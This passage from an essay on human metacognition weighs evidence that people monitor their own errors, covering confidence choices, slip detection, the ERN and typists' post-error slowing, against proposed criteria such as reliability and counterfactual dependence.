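People may use simple rules even to judge their own confidence. *Knowing that you know that you know?* reanalysed an experiment in which 12 experienced observers made pairs of visual judgements, rated their confidence in each, and then chose the judgement on which their confidence had been more accurate. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on the chosen trials, as measured by AUROC. But this advantage was no longer reliable when chosen trials were compared with unchosen trials that had similar confidence ratings. The observers could have achieved it just by choosing the judgement with the more extreme rating. The chosen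 trials still scored better on another measure, so this rule may not be the whole explanation.

Some psychologists would say that a feeling of knowing is by definition a judgement about one's own knowledge, whatever cues produce it. Proust objects that this uses a definition to settle a question about how minds work.

### Sorting the human cases

| Human case | Beats chance | Reliable | Works across domains | Depends on the error |
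|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing slips in fast, easy tasks | Yes | Often | Probably | Probably |
| Judging answers about unseen digits | Yes | No | Not shown | Unclear |
| Blind insight | Probably, but unreplicated | No | Not shown | Unclear |
| Confidence based on cues | Usually | Varies with the cue | Where the cue still predicts accuracy | Usually not |

People detect slips best, but a strict reliability bar could exclude them even there. If the bar required detecting 85% of errors, the people who saw the digits in Charles and colleagues' first experiment would pass, but those in Murphy and colleagues' colour-word task, who reported 68% of their errors, would fail. It would be odd to conclude that only the first group monitored themselves, since the second group did a different task and had to report errors without a prompt. People might fall below almost any minimum for mistakes caused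 by missing knowledge.

There is reasonable evidence that slip detection is general. Shalgi and Deouell report that the ERN appears regardless of which sense receives the stimulus or how people respond, both in tasks that require choosing a response and in tasks that require withholding one. This does not show that a single monitor covers every domain, and the evidence on whether people's metacognitive efficiency correlates across tasks is mixed. Tests of quick responses also don't show whether someone can tell when they have misunderstood a legal argument.

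For counterfactual dependence, some of the best evidence comes from typing. Charles and colleagues cite an experiment by Logan and Crump in which skilled typists slowed down after real errors even when they were misled into thinking they had typed correctly, so the slowing depended on the error itself rather than on their belief about it. Ficarella, Rochet and Burle, in *Becoming aware of subliminal responses*, studied even smaller errors, in which the muscles for the wrong response begin to contract but stop before the person makes it. People correct these efficiently but are poor at detecting them consciously. In both cases, people react to their errors better than they report them, so a test based only on reports would underestimate human monitoring.

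The counterfactual dependence bar also separates human judgements that everyday language treats alike. A student who notices that she has written 54 for 7 × 8 would meet it, while one who rechecks an answer because it took her a long time would usually fail, like the tired pilot, even if she catches just as many errors. A defender of this bar could say that the second student is monitoring how hard she found the question, which is a fact about herself but not about her error.
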